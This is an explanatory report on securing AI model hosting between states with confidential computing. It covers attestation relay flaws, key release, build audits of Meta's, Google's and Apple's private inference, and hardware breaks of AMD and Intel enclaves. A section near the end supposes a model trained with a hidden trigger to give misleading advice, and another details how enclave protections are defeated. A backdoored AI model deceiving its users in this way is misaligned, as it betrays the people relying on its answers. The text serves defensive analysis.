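| 5. The attestation number and the early exporter | – |
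| 6. The attestation number and the server's public key | Cocos AI; Contrast, from Edgeless Systems; a demonstration program of the Confidential Computing Consortium; Meta's updated specification, as listed in September |
| 7. The attestation number, the public key and the early exporter | A draft internet standard |

The first method is the easiest to defeat, and the attacker does not have to steal anything to do it. Suppose U sends the number 4821. The attacker forwards it to the genuine enclave, gets back a signed report containing 4821, and passes the report to U over his own connection. U sees the right number in a genuine report, so it sends its draft to the attacker.

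The sixth method makes this harder because the server must also prove that it has the private key matching the public key in the report, so an attacker must first extract that private key from the enclave. Miladinovic and colleagues accept that Cocos AI's security depended on one assumption, that an attacker could not extract the key.

A toy version of the calculation that TLS uses to agree on a secret shows what was missing. Both sides raise 5 to a private power, divide by 23 and send the remainder. U picks 6 and sends 8, since 5⁶ leaves 8. The enclave picks 15 and sends 19. Each then raises the other's number to its own private power:

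U: 19⁶ leaves 2. Enclave: 8¹⁵ leaves 2.

They now share the secret 2 without having sent it. Real connections use numbers far too large for an eavesdropper to work backwards. An attacker in the middle picks 13 and sends U 21 in place of the enclave's 19. U computes 21⁶, which leaves 18. The attacker also gets 18, but the enclave still has 2. If the report had contained a hash of the shared secret, U would have noticed the mismatch and ended the connection. None of the seven methods includes the shared secret, so an attacker with the stolen private key can vouch for his own 21.

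Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels of binding, in which a report is tied to the shared secret, to the key that encrypts the handshake (the opening exchange of messages), or to the key that encrypts the data afterwards. U's draft is encrypted with the last of these keys, so U needs the third level. But TLS computes the data key from the whole handshake, including the message that carries the report, so the report cannot contain a value derived from that key. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can reach the second level at most, and recommend attesting after the handshake, when the data key exists.

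### How serious the flaw was, and the replies

The public record of the flaw in Cocos AI is CVE-2026-33697. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on AMD and Intel hardware. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and reports that no patch existed when the entry was published.

Sardar and colleagues compare that 7.5 with lower scores for well-known attacks on the chips themselves and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison is not very convincing, because two of the hardware attacks on their list have no score and the relay attack on Cocos AI requires a stolen key, which usually means another defence has already failed. A host that can extract a private key from an enclave may well be able to read the draft there too. The flaw still matters, because a key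 can also leak through a coding error or because somebody outside the enclave supplied it at start-up. In either case, the attacker needs no further access to the enclave's memory.

Some later findings were worse. In August 2026 Cocos AI published an advisory, with a severity score of 9.1, warning that its client could accept an AMD report with an empty free field. Such a report is not tied to any particular session. The security firm Trail of Bits had earlier audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues, citing Sardar's team, note that the audit did not use formal methods.

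Several developers have since withdrawn or revised their work. The consortium's demonstration program was archived on 22 July 2026, and one of the draft standards was withdrawn by its authors the next day. The developer Privasys published seven advisories in early September and moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* presents version 0.9.0 as a fix that reaches the second level of binding. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still regarded Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

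When attestation happens after the handshake, the connection opens before U has checked the enclave, so U's software has to hold the draft back until it has. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool called TLSLatch that enforces this wait by blocking outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. It attests that the server's number in the key exchange came from inside the enclave. In the toy example, U would learn that the enclave had produced 19, not the 21 that arrived. TLSLatch works with existing applications and certificates unchanged, which should make it easier for a government to adopt.

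Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. He correctly stresses that the researchers broke a way of using attestation and left the hardware's isolation and signatures intact. He recommends attesting the enclave first, giving it a secret if it passes, and building the encrypted connection from that secret. This is close to what D does when it releases K.

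Van Lare's method stops H's laboratory server only if the service handing out secrets also checks which machine is requesting them. He claims the method stops diversion because an impostor machine "could not attest" and so never gets the secret. But a diverted connection can end at a genuine enclave with the right software, and that enclave would pass attestation.

### Where the key service sits

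K could be in H's cloud, on D's own machines or inside an enclave.

The big cloud providers sell key services that apply rules such as "release this key only to an enclave with this measurement". If D uses the one in H's cloud, setup is easy and the key is close to the servers. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that cloud services usually have a control plane. These are administrative tools that can shut services down, duplicate them or change their configuration, including their security policies. H's administrators could use them to change the rule so that K goes to a different machine. A provider can restrict its own staff, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find it hard to verify the restrictions. When H is a state, D would be giving the key to the party it wants to keep out. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told The Register, in a statement quoted by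 Sardar and colleagues, that confidential computing does not remove dependence on services such as key management.

If D runs the key service on its own machines, H cannot change the rules for releasing keys. D's staff can still override them, but that hardly matters for the weights, which D owns. This arrangement protects U less, because D could approve new software that copies U's questions, and only U's own check of the measurement would reveal it.

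Alternatively, the key service can itself run in an enclave and generate K there, so even D never sees it. For the models most worth stealing, the RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise calls for a key generated and stored inside the enclave. But an enclave loses its memory when the power goes off, so somebody has to keep a recovery secret outside it for when the machine restarts.

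A flaw in Contrast shows how attestation can go wrong. Contrast's users check a service called the coordinator, which holds a secret seed, to trust the rest of the system. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025), a recovering coordinator did not verify the seed it received. An attacker could set up a coordinator that passed validation but used the attacker's own seed, redirect traffic to it and impersonate the real one under certain conditions.

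| Place of the key service | Who could send K to the wrong machine | Who could withhold K |
|---|---|---|
| H's cloud | H's administrators | H |
| D's machines | D's staff | D, or H by blocking the connection |
| An enclave in H's building | Whoever controls its software updates or its recovery secret, or breaks the enclave | H, by switching it off |

In most arrangements between states, D should keep the key service on its own machines. An enclave on D's premises would add protection against D's staff, and H could not shut it down.

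### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open standard for this kind of key release, called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for cases where the machines are on U's territory. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that AI companies face growing demands to hand over models for use on customers' own infrastructure, including "sovereign clouds" within one country's borders. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the purpose is to protect "the model from the customer".

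The enclave requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The processor's report, and the GPU's where D requires one, link the challenge, the measurement and a transport key that the broker will use to send the decryption key, K. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts K so that only this enclave can decrypt it. If any check fails, the broker does not send K. D can withdraw access later if the agreed conditions change.

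OPAQUE published the specification as a developer preview, with software and 91 test cases at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). The tests use made-up certificate roots and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. In the public demonstration, the broker and the protected workload run inside one ordinary program with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests shows that a developer's code follows the standard's logic, but doesn't verify anything about the server in U's building. OPAQUE says that it also ran the exchange on real hardware, using an H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. D would need to run a similar test on the machines it plans to use.

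OPAQUE acknowledges a more serious limit of the standard, which is that the broker cannot tell whether a valid signature came from the chip or from somebody who has extracted the chip's signing key. Suppose U's technicians have extracted such a key. Using an ordinary computer, they ask the broker for a challenge and write their own report, with the right measurement, the latest firmware version and a public key of their own. They sign it with the stolen key. The report passes every check, so the broker sends them K. The vendor can revoke the stolen key only after learning of the theft, and by then U may have had the weights for months.

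### Who can switch the model off

Whoever controls K also decides whether U can use the model, even if the machines are in U's own territory. If D withholds K the next time a server restarts, U will still have the GPUs but will be unable to decrypt the model. D's government could order D to do this in a trade dispute, and a vendor could cause the same result by revoking the chips' certificates.

When H has the machines, it can switch them off or give the GPUs to another customer. Enclaves don't prevent this, because they don't guarantee availability. U would at least notice an outage, whereas it might never notice a copied draft.

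The power to withdraw K quickly also protects D when someone finds a flaw. Suppose the serving software must renew its permission every 24 hours and deletes K if it cannot. If D learns of a firmware flaw on Monday morning and stops renewing permission, every enclave whose software still works as intended will have deleted K by Tuesday morning. But if D's government imposes sanctions on U that Monday, the trade ministry also loses the model by Tuesday morning. With a 30-day permission, U could have up to a month to find a replacement, but flawed enclaves could also keep K for up to a month. The cryptography works the same way whether D withdraws K for security or political reasons, so U and D have to settle the renewal interval, and the notice that D must give, by contract or treaty.

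## How each party checks the code inside the enclave

U can learn from a valid report which program a genuine chip started, but not whether D wrote that program to copy U's questions. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its product documentation, lists what the company's technology does not protect against, including a malicious program supplied by the model's provider, vulnerable serving code, and an application that writes users' data into its own logs.

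Before U can rely on a measurement, somebody it trusts has to read the source code, and somebody has to show that the binary, the file the machine runs, was built from that code. U also has to be sure that the enclave answering its trade ministry runs the version the auditors read, not one made specially for the ministry. D needs the same checks because its weights pass through the same program.

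### From source code to binary

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code, and they describe two ways to own it. The model's owner and the host can share it between themselves, or they can publish it. If they don't publish it, the data's owner, U, would have to negotiate its own right to read it.

U's auditors would look for anything the program does with a question besides answering it, such as saving it to disk or connecting to anyone except the user. Much of the code they have to read comes from outside D and H, because an enclave usually contains an operating system, a language interpreter and ready-made libraries. A flaw in any of these can expose the draft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs.

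The audit is useless if the running binary differs from the audited source. If D builds the binary, U and H cannot be sure D has not added code that copies the questions. If H builds it, D has the same worry about its weights. So no single party can control the build, even if everybody trusts the source and nobody has hacked the build machine.

The best solution is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces an identical file. D builds the program and publishes the binary. U and H build it too, compare their results with D's, and discard their own copies. Ordinary builds fail this test for minor reasons. For example, a compiler may write the current time into the file, which changes the hash. Compiling the program, packing it into a container, and turning the container into an enclave image must all be repeatable.

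If U, H and D all used the same sabotaged compiler, their binaries would match, but all three would be compromised. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk whose speaker showed that one enclave build system downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

Without a reproducible build, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, but this is slow and could easily miss a small change. Alternatively, a third party can build the program and publish evidence that it did so honestly, but U and D would then depend on the third party.

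A small change can be enough, as an audit of Meta's Private Processing shows. This system runs AI models on WhatsApp messages inside AMD and NVIDIA enclaves so that Meta cannot read them. Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit in February 2025, with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem and described how an insider could exploit it.

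When the enclave starts, a small program called the bootloader checks the hashes of the files it loads next. Each hash is 32 bytes long. In the auditors' scenario, a Meta engineer slips in a bootloader that compares only the first four bytes. It behaves normally in every test, so Meta approves the new measurement and publishes it. The engineer then varies a malicious startup file until its first four bytes match:

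4 bytes = 32 bits, so a match takes about 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion attempts.

At a million attempts a second, that takes about 72 minutes. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which no computer could make. The malicious file gives the engineer full control of the enclave, and its measurement is still the approved one.

Meta has since automated its builds, recorded where each component comes from and based more of the system on published code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. However, the full audit lists this problem as only partly resolved, because outsiders still could not rebuild the images from source.

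### One version for everybody

Suppose the auditors approve version 12. D could run version 12 for them and a doctored version, 12b, for the trade ministry. If U's computers accept only the measurement of version 12, they will reject 12b. A service with millions of users and frequent releases cannot easily give every user a fixed list of accepted measurements, so Apple, Google and Meta use public logs instead.

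A transparency log is a public list of measurements that the operator can add to but not change or delete. The user's device connects to an enclave only after receiving proof that the enclave's measurement is in the log. D can still add 12b, but every inspector can then find the entry. States that share a model would benefit from such a log even if each also kept its own list, because a version made to spy on one state would be visible to all the others.

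The log's operator could also cheat by deleting an entry or showing U one list and the inspectors another. Many logs guard against this with a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and repeats this until a single value, called the root, remains. In a log with eight entries, the operator can prove that entry 3 is there by supplying three hashes: that of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. U recomputes the root from entry 3 and these hashes, then compares it with the published root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can demand proof that entries have only been added since then. U and the other states can also compare roots to find out whether the operator has shown them different lists.

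Meta's log does not have this structure. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes it as "a simple log maintained by a third party", the internet company Cloudflare, which numbers, timestamps and signs each entry. Hess and colleagues objected that users depend on one honest operator. Meta replied that an attacker would need two separate companies to cooperate, and left the problem for a later version. That is a fair answer for somebody worried about a rogue employee, but Meta and Cloudflare are both American companies, and a foreign ministry would have to consider that one government could put pressure on both.

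The auditors also found mistakes in how Meta used the log. WhatsApp did not check which of several logs a measurement came from, so an engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log that nobody watched. Old entries never expired, so an insider could have brought back a version with a known flaw. When the check on the model files failed, the service started anyway. Meta has fixed all three problems.

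### What happens at each update

Each party has to repeat the reading, building and comparing for every update. Meta releases a new version of its base image every week to pick up fixes to the Linux kernel. It archives the file, sends the hash to Cloudflare, receives a signature and later gives the file to eligible researchers. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each Cloudflare signature on the list is valid for 24 hours. A host that blocked new copies of the list could therefore keep a withdrawn version in use for up to a day.

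Researchers do not always get the file promptly. A software supplier may tell Meta about a security flaw in confidence, and Meta then installs the fix but withholds the file until the supplier publicly discloses the flaw. Meta says this typically takes up to 90 days and can take longer. At one release a week, about 13 versions could go into service in 90 days. The auditors found that an image expires after three weeks, so outsiders might not be able to read it until more than two months after it expired.

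A log lets U discover a malicious version only after it has run, when H may already have read the draft. A government would do better to approve each version before using it. Its auditors would read the changes, rebuild the program and only then add the new measurement to those the ministries' computers accept.

Requiring prior approval can delay urgent fixes. Suppose that on Monday somebody publishes a flaw that lets H into the enclave, D has a fix by Tuesday, and U's auditors need a week to review it. Until they finish, the ministry must use a version that H can break into, accept one its auditors have not read, or manage without the model. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta bring in an independent reviewer who can examine secret fixes early and publish a verdict. U could insist on naming such a reviewer itself.

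### What three companies let outsiders check

Meta, Google and Apple designed their systems for phone users, and none of these systems connects a government to a model that another state hosts. They are still useful evidence, because each company promises users that it cannot read their requests and has to give outsiders some way to check this.

Meta has the most detailed public record. Besides the binaries, researchers may inspect the list of withdrawn versions and the identities of the servers' processors. Meta keeps the models and the system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives with every request) private. Trail of Bits audited the system and reported 28 problems, eight of high severity. Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four, and left eight, all of low or informational severity. NCC Group (2025) audited the same system separately, mainly by reviewing source code. CyberInsider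 reports that this audit took 115 person-days. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities across the two audits.

Some of the worst problems came from data that the enclave loaded after the chip took the measurement. At startup, the host could pass in settings, including LD_PRELOAD, which makes a program load extra code before its own. A Meta insider could have used it to run code that recorded every message, and the attestation report would still have looked correct. The host also supplied unmeasured tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present. It could have used false tables to add a fake device with permission to read the enclave's memory. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of harmless settings and includes the hash of the correct tables in the measurement.

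Hess and colleagues also found that the enclaves did not check NVIDIA's attestation reports, and that the app accepted whatever firmware version a server reported without comparing it with AMD's certificate. Meta fixed both problems. It has only partly fixed another, which is that the app could not tell Meta's machines from others. The diversion attack on attested connections exploits this weakness. Meta now publishes the identities of its processors, but nobody outside the company can confirm that those processors are in Meta's buildings.

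Even if the Trail of Bits audit had found no problems, it would not have shown that the enclave was secure, because the team did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware or test physical attacks.

Google, a frontier developer, serves its own models this way. Google's *Private AI Compute* says that phone features can use its most capable Gemini models inside the protected system. The models run on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs, so Google is the host, the model developer and the chipmaker.

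*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100-person-day review of Google's system by NCC Group. The reviewers found that timing patterns in the relay that hides users' internet addresses might unmask some users, that attackers could overload parts of the system, and that the connection protocol did not check a full record of its own messages. They rated the timing attack hard to exploit and the other problems low risk. Google said it was working on fixes for the overload problems, and argued that the noise from many simultaneous users already protects against the timing attack. The review did not cover the AMD-based enclave platform. To test whether a crash would expose user data, the reviewers had to watch over a shared screen as a Google employee crashed the programs.

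A more serious limit of the design is that a user's phone does not check the hardware's attestation report. The phone encrypts the request with a public key built into its software, and Google's key store decrypts it only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's report. Anderson and colleagues conclude that data could reach outsiders only if Google, "as a whole organization", decided to allow it. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that copied every request.

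The reviewers thought this was unavoidable because Google makes the chips, and said that users get strong protection against malicious insiders. But when the host is a hostile state, U has to guard against the whole organisation.

At launch, Google published hashes of its server programs in a public ledger. Outsiders can use them to detect changes to a program but not to learn what it does. In its technical brief, Google describes the audit as a foundational step and promises deeper independent checks later, including access to the attestation evidence.

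Apple's Private Cloud Compute first ran only on servers with Apple chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension to Google's data centres, with a preview in the summer of 2026, on servers that use Intel TDX and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Google hosts the system, but Apple controls the software, and Apple's devices trust only versions that Apple has approved. This is the closest of the three to a neutral host between states, because the host does not write the code that handles the questions.

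Apple says it will publish every binary, provide research tools and give researchers in its bug bounty programme access to live servers in a research mode. Google Cloud says it and Apple built an open-source version of the host's software so that outsiders can inspect it. But Apple phased in the full set of protections during the preview, so the earliest users had fewer. Apple has also published source code for only some components, so researchers have to reverse-engineer most of the binaries.

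| System | What outsiders can inspect | What stays closed | Who could put a dishonest version into service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | Binaries, withdrawn versions, processor identities | Models and system prompts | Meta, if researchers miss the change or receive the file too late |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Hashes of server programs, the source of the connection library, a summary of the audit | Most source code and the attestation evidence | Google as an organisation |
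| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Binaries, research tools, live research servers | Much of the source code | Apple, if researchers miss the change |

In all three systems, the company that writes the software also builds it and decides when to replace it. A government with U's bargaining power could ask for more, including the right to build the binary itself.

### When the developer will not show its code

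D may refuse to let U read the serving software. The code that runs a large model quickly can take years to develop, and it reveals the model's architecture, meaning the order and layout of its calculations. But U wants to read all the code that handles its questions.

NVIDIA suggests that instead of reading each other's source code, the parties can usually agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys. U would then know that nobody had changed D's software since D signed it, but would have to rely on D's account of what the software does. NVIDIA accepts that deployments needing high assurance may still require a source review, an outside audit or proof from a reproducible build. A deployment that handles a foreign ministry's traffic surely needs high assurance.

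D could keep its secrets out of the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader, a program that receives both the weights and the architecture as encrypted data. The architecture is then a list of steps for the loader to follow, which might be to multiply the input by table 1, replace negative numbers with zero and multiply the result by table 2. The loader carries out only the operations on a published list, which does not include opening a network connection. U can read the whole loader without seeing the architecture. The same loader can run many models, so it may rarely need to change, which would make U's audits much easier.

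This works only if the model files contain only data. Meta originally stored its models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. An auditor could have approved the loader and still missed malicious code hidden among the weights. After the audit, Meta switched to serving software that does not load pickle files.

The loader can also slow D's model down. If D has written its own fast code for a new kind of calculation, it must publish that code or use a slower public version. A developer whose advantage lies mostly in its weights will find this easier to accept than one that has invested heavily in cheap serving.

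If D insists on keeping some code secret, inspectors could read it under a secrecy agreement, as outside reviewers do with Meta's private models and prompts. U should choose some of the inspectors and have them build the binary on D's premises. They could then bring home the measurement without the code. U would still have to trust their competence, and they would need to return for every update.

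The inspectors' approval must also apply to exactly the files that the enclave later loads. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's hashes for private files covered their contents and alphabetical order but not their names. Suppose reviewers see a file of instructions for long conversations, followed by one for short conversations. An insider could rename the files without changing their order or the hash, so that the enclave used the instructions for short conversations in long ones. An insider could also include a harmful file that appears unused, wait for reviewers to ignore it, and then rename it so that the enclave loads it. Meta has not fixed this, arguing that its private files cannot run code and that internal reviews make the attack harder.

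The remaining option is to let D's secret code run but control what it can send out. A small open program inside the enclave would pass each question to the secret code, receive the answer and block every other connection. Google and Meta already use parts of this approach. Google's servers have lists of permitted outgoing connections, and Meta runs its applications in containers and lets out only log messages that match patterns in the measured image.

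But the answers can leak secrets. D's code could store the ministry's draft and output it later, when one of D's own staff sends a prearranged question. Meta reduces this risk by discarding the model's working memory after each request. Secret code that handles 32 customers' requests at once could still hide part of one customer's text in another's answer. U can prevent this by reserving whole servers, which is realistic for a government that needs a hundred of them anyway. Even then, secret code could encode information in the timing or length of its answers, which H can observe.

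The best deal for U is probably an open loader on reserved servers, with inspectors checking any code that D cannot safely publish. Programs that screen questions or answers for misuse need the same scrutiny, because they read the same text.

### What the code cannot reveal about the weights

A loader that works as intended will still run a model that was trained to mislead. D could train the model to give good advice on almost everything but to recommend early concessions whenever a draft concerns steel tariffs with H. The loader would contain no trace of this, because the behaviour would be spread across billions of model weights, which nobody can read the way an auditor reads source code.

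Testing helps only if the testers try inputs close to the subject that triggers the behaviour. If the trigger is three particular words in a row and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take almost four years. U's testers can improve their chances by concentrating on U's real disputes, but if the enclave fails, running those tests on H's machines could reveal what U cares about.

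The loader stops a dishonest model from opening a connection, so the model can harm U only through its answers, unless U lets it use tools such as web search or runs the code it writes. If a public log also includes the hash of the weights, D would have to give every state the same model, and a model trained to mislead U could also mislead other customers who ask similar questions. For important decisions, U can put the same question to a model from an unrelated developer and have its own officials investigate any disagreement.

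## Breaks that need only control of the host's software

Even if U reads the loader, rebuilds it and checks its measurement, H can still read U's draft if the processor fails to keep H out of the enclave's memory. Researchers have found several attacks that do this using only software H already controls. H doesn't need a laboratory and doesn't have to open a server. Once someone has written an attack, H can run it on every vulnerable machine in the building.

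The host's software here means the hypervisor and the boot firmware, which sets up a server's hardware each time the power comes on. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) says AMD's design trusts only the hardware, its microcode (low-level instructions built into the processor), the security processor's firmware and the virtual machine itself. The design assumes everything else may be hostile. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same assumption at Intel, whose list of possible attackers includes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the boot firmware. AMD can say that it never promised to stop physical attacks, but it can't say the same when a hostile hypervisor reads an enclave, because its product is meant to prevent that.

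The Fabricked attack on AMD's processors requires control of the host's software. H has that control from the first day, and U is paying for a processor that should make it harmless. One reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* complained that the flaw needs "a level of access where computer security is the least of your issues". That objection would be fair for an ordinary server, but it does not apply here.

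### Fabricked

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric. The fabric sends each memory request either to the memory chips or to a device such as a network card, according to routing rules that firmware writes at boot. Motherboards differ, so AMD lets the motherboard's own firmware write the rules for devices. That firmware should then signal the security processor to lock those rules.

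Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich found two mistakes in this arrangement. The security processor never checked that the rules were locked before it switched on SEV-SNP. The fabric also applied the device rules to the security processor's own requests before it checked the memory rules, so a false device rule could divert data on its way to memory.

Together, the mistakes let H sabotage the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. That table should detect when H swaps page 100 for page 200. The security processor writes the table's first entries, but the fabric discards them, and the chip still reports that SEV-SNP has started normally. The table keeps whatever contents H gave it. Because the table also protects the memory it is stored in, H can keep changing it.

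The researchers used this to read a virtual machine's memory. The security processor keeps a record for each virtual machine that includes whether its owner permits debugging. When debugging is on, the host can have the security processor decrypt the machine's memory. U would refuse to connect if the attestation report showed that debugging was on, so H changes the setting only after U has checked the report. Because the record is encrypted, H can only scramble the setting, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on, but H can try again without the virtual machine detecting it. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. H could then read both the ministry's draft and K, the key to D's weights.

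They also forged reports. Suppose H boots version 12 of the loader, which U's auditors approved, and records its measurement. H then boots version 12b, which copies every question, and overwrites 12b's measurement with the recorded one. The chip signs a report that gives 12b the measurement of version 12. The forgery worked every time, and it makes U's audit useless because U can no longer tell whether H is running the approved version.

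Schlüter and colleagues tested one server with a processor from Zen 5, then AMD's newest generation. They had no suitable motherboard for testing Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they avoided testing on commercial clouds for fear of disabling a rented machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but lists new firmware for all three generations.

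AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, based on a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality. The confidentiality rating is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads all of a virtual machine's memory. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe the flaw as compromising both confidentiality and integrity. U's security staff should therefore not use AMD's scores to decide which bulletins to read.

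AMD's description covers only the missing check on the lock. The researchers could not establish whether the fabric's odd routing comes from firmware, which AMD can update, or from the silicon, which it can't. They say that a locked fabric and a corrected memory map are enough to stop Fabricked. Two other attacks have succeeded against the same start-up machinery, however. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* reports an earlier one from ETH Zurich, which exploited a timing gap while the security processor prepared the same table. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack through the fabric, which moves the addresses of internal devices to make the security processor write values the attacker chose. Given these three breaks, there are probably more.

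### Who could have read what before the patch

The researchers told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it on 14 August. Fixed firmware for the Zen 5 servers is dated 26 November, with the older generations following on 2 and 15 December. AMD published its bulletin on 14 April 2026. From the first report to publication took 254 days:

3 August to 26 November: 115 days without a fix.

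26 November to 14 April: 139 days with a fix but no public explanation.

| Period | Who knew of the flaw | What U could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3 August 2025 | Anyone who had found it and kept quiet | Nothing specific |
| 3 August to 26 November 2025 | The researchers, AMD and anyone who had found it separately | Nothing specific |
| 26 November 2025 to 14 April 2026 | Also hosts that AMD had briefed or that had studied the new firmware | Insist on the newest firmware without knowing why |
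| After 14 April 2026 | Everybody | Refuse versions below AMD's stated minimum |

During the first 115 days of this timeline, any host that knew of the flaw and ran Zen 5 servers could have read everything in its customers' confidential virtual machines. That includes U's questions and answers, the session keys that protect them on the network, and K, which would have exposed D's model. No evidence has emerged that anybody did this, but the virtual machine could not have detected it.

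The next 139 days were in some ways worse for U. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the patch, even though the provider may be the attacker. Google Cloud had already applied the fix by the day AMD published. A hostile H with the same early access could have compared the old firmware with the new, worked out what AMD had changed, and left the old version on the servers that U used.

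Suppose the trade ministry sent its draft on 15 January 2026, when the fix was 50 days old. If H had kept the old firmware, the attestation report would have shown the old version number, but U's list of acceptable versions would probably still have included that version, because nobody had told U to remove it.

### The root seed on Milan chips

U's defence against old firmware depends on the link between AMD's signing key and the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026) showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that this link can fail completely on one generation of chips.

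AMD's older processors signed every report with the same key, whatever firmware they ran. An attacker could install an old version with a known hole, steal the key and forge reports for any version. For SEV-SNP, AMD introduced a chain of hashes that starts from a secret seed in the chip. Versions run from 0 to 255. In outline:

value for version n = the seed, hashed 255 − n times

The chip hashes the seed 247 times for version 8 and 248 times for version 7, and uses the result to make its signing key. Since a hash is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, someone who breaks into version 7 can use its value to calculate the one for version 6, but not the one for version 8. AMD repeats the procedure for each of three layers of updatable code.

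The chain protects U only as long as the seed stays secret. Anyone who has the seed can hash it 247 times for version 8, 246 times for version 9, or as many times as needed for a version that AMD has not yet written.

Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted the seed from AMD's Milan processors (the EPYC 7003 series), the first to support SEV-SNP. They began with a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021 without technical details. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware file but not the decrypted program, so an attacker who interferes with the decryption can run his own code under a valid signature. The flawed code is built into the silicon, so AMD could not repair it. Instead, AMD raised the version number of later firmware, which limited an attacker to the signing key of an old version. Shen and Qin agree that this measure was cryptographically sound.

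They then turned to the fuses, the one-time switches in which the factory stores the seed. AMD had blocked its firmware from reading the fuses but not from setting more of them. An attacker can work out all 256 bits of the seed by setting more fuses and observing how this changes the chip's signing key. The attacker can also use the fuses to make the chip accept their own firmware, labelled version 255. The value for that version is the seed itself.

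Earlier researchers had extracted the same secret from AMD chips by disturbing the voltage, which required opening the server. Shen and Qin needed only software, and they have published their code. The same attack does not work on the newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips because they also check a hash of the decrypted firmware.

AMD received the report on the fuses on 8 April 2026 and answered on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attacker first has to exploit the older flaw. This answer is weak because the older flaw is permanent and lets the owner of a Milan server return to the 2021 firmware at any time. Shen and Qin showed that the hash chain, which AMD designed to make such a return harmless, fails to do so.

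With the seed, H can forge reports without running an enclave, and a key broker like OPAQUE's could not distinguish them from genuine ones. The seed also never changes, so a previous owner of the server, or anyone who handled it on the way to the data centre, might have a copy.

The Milan attack also undermines the patch for Fabricked. AMD tells customers with Milan (7003) chips to check that the version in the report is high enough, but a host with the seed can sign a report with any version. U and D should refuse all Milan chips. This is safe because each seed belongs to one chip, and a Milan seed can't forge a report from a newer processor.

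### The flaw in Intel's live migration

Cloud providers like to move virtual machines between servers without stopping them, for example to replace a faulty part. Intel added this feature, called live migration, in version 1.5 of TDX, which made the TDX module much more complicated. Swidowski and colleagues at Google count 34,862 lines of code added since version 1.0 for migration and the other new features.

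Researchers who reviewed the module with Intel's help in 2025 found a flaw, CVE-2025-30513, that gave the host full access to a migrating virtual machine. When a virtual machine moves, the module on the receiving server first imports the virtual machine's fixed settings, including whether the owner allows migration and debugging. It refuses any machine that allows both. But the import could pause halfway, letting the host call a different command meant for setting up new machines. That command could fail and still leave a changed setting behind. The import then resumed without checking the settings again, and the machine arrived with debugging on.

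H does not need a second server, because it can act as both sender and receiver on one machine. It can also start a migration and never finish it, reading memory for as long as it likes. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers warned that a host can begin a migration at any point in a virtual machine's life, so the attack can follow a successful attestation. The ministry would see a clean report and send the draft, with no sign that H had begun migrating the enclave.

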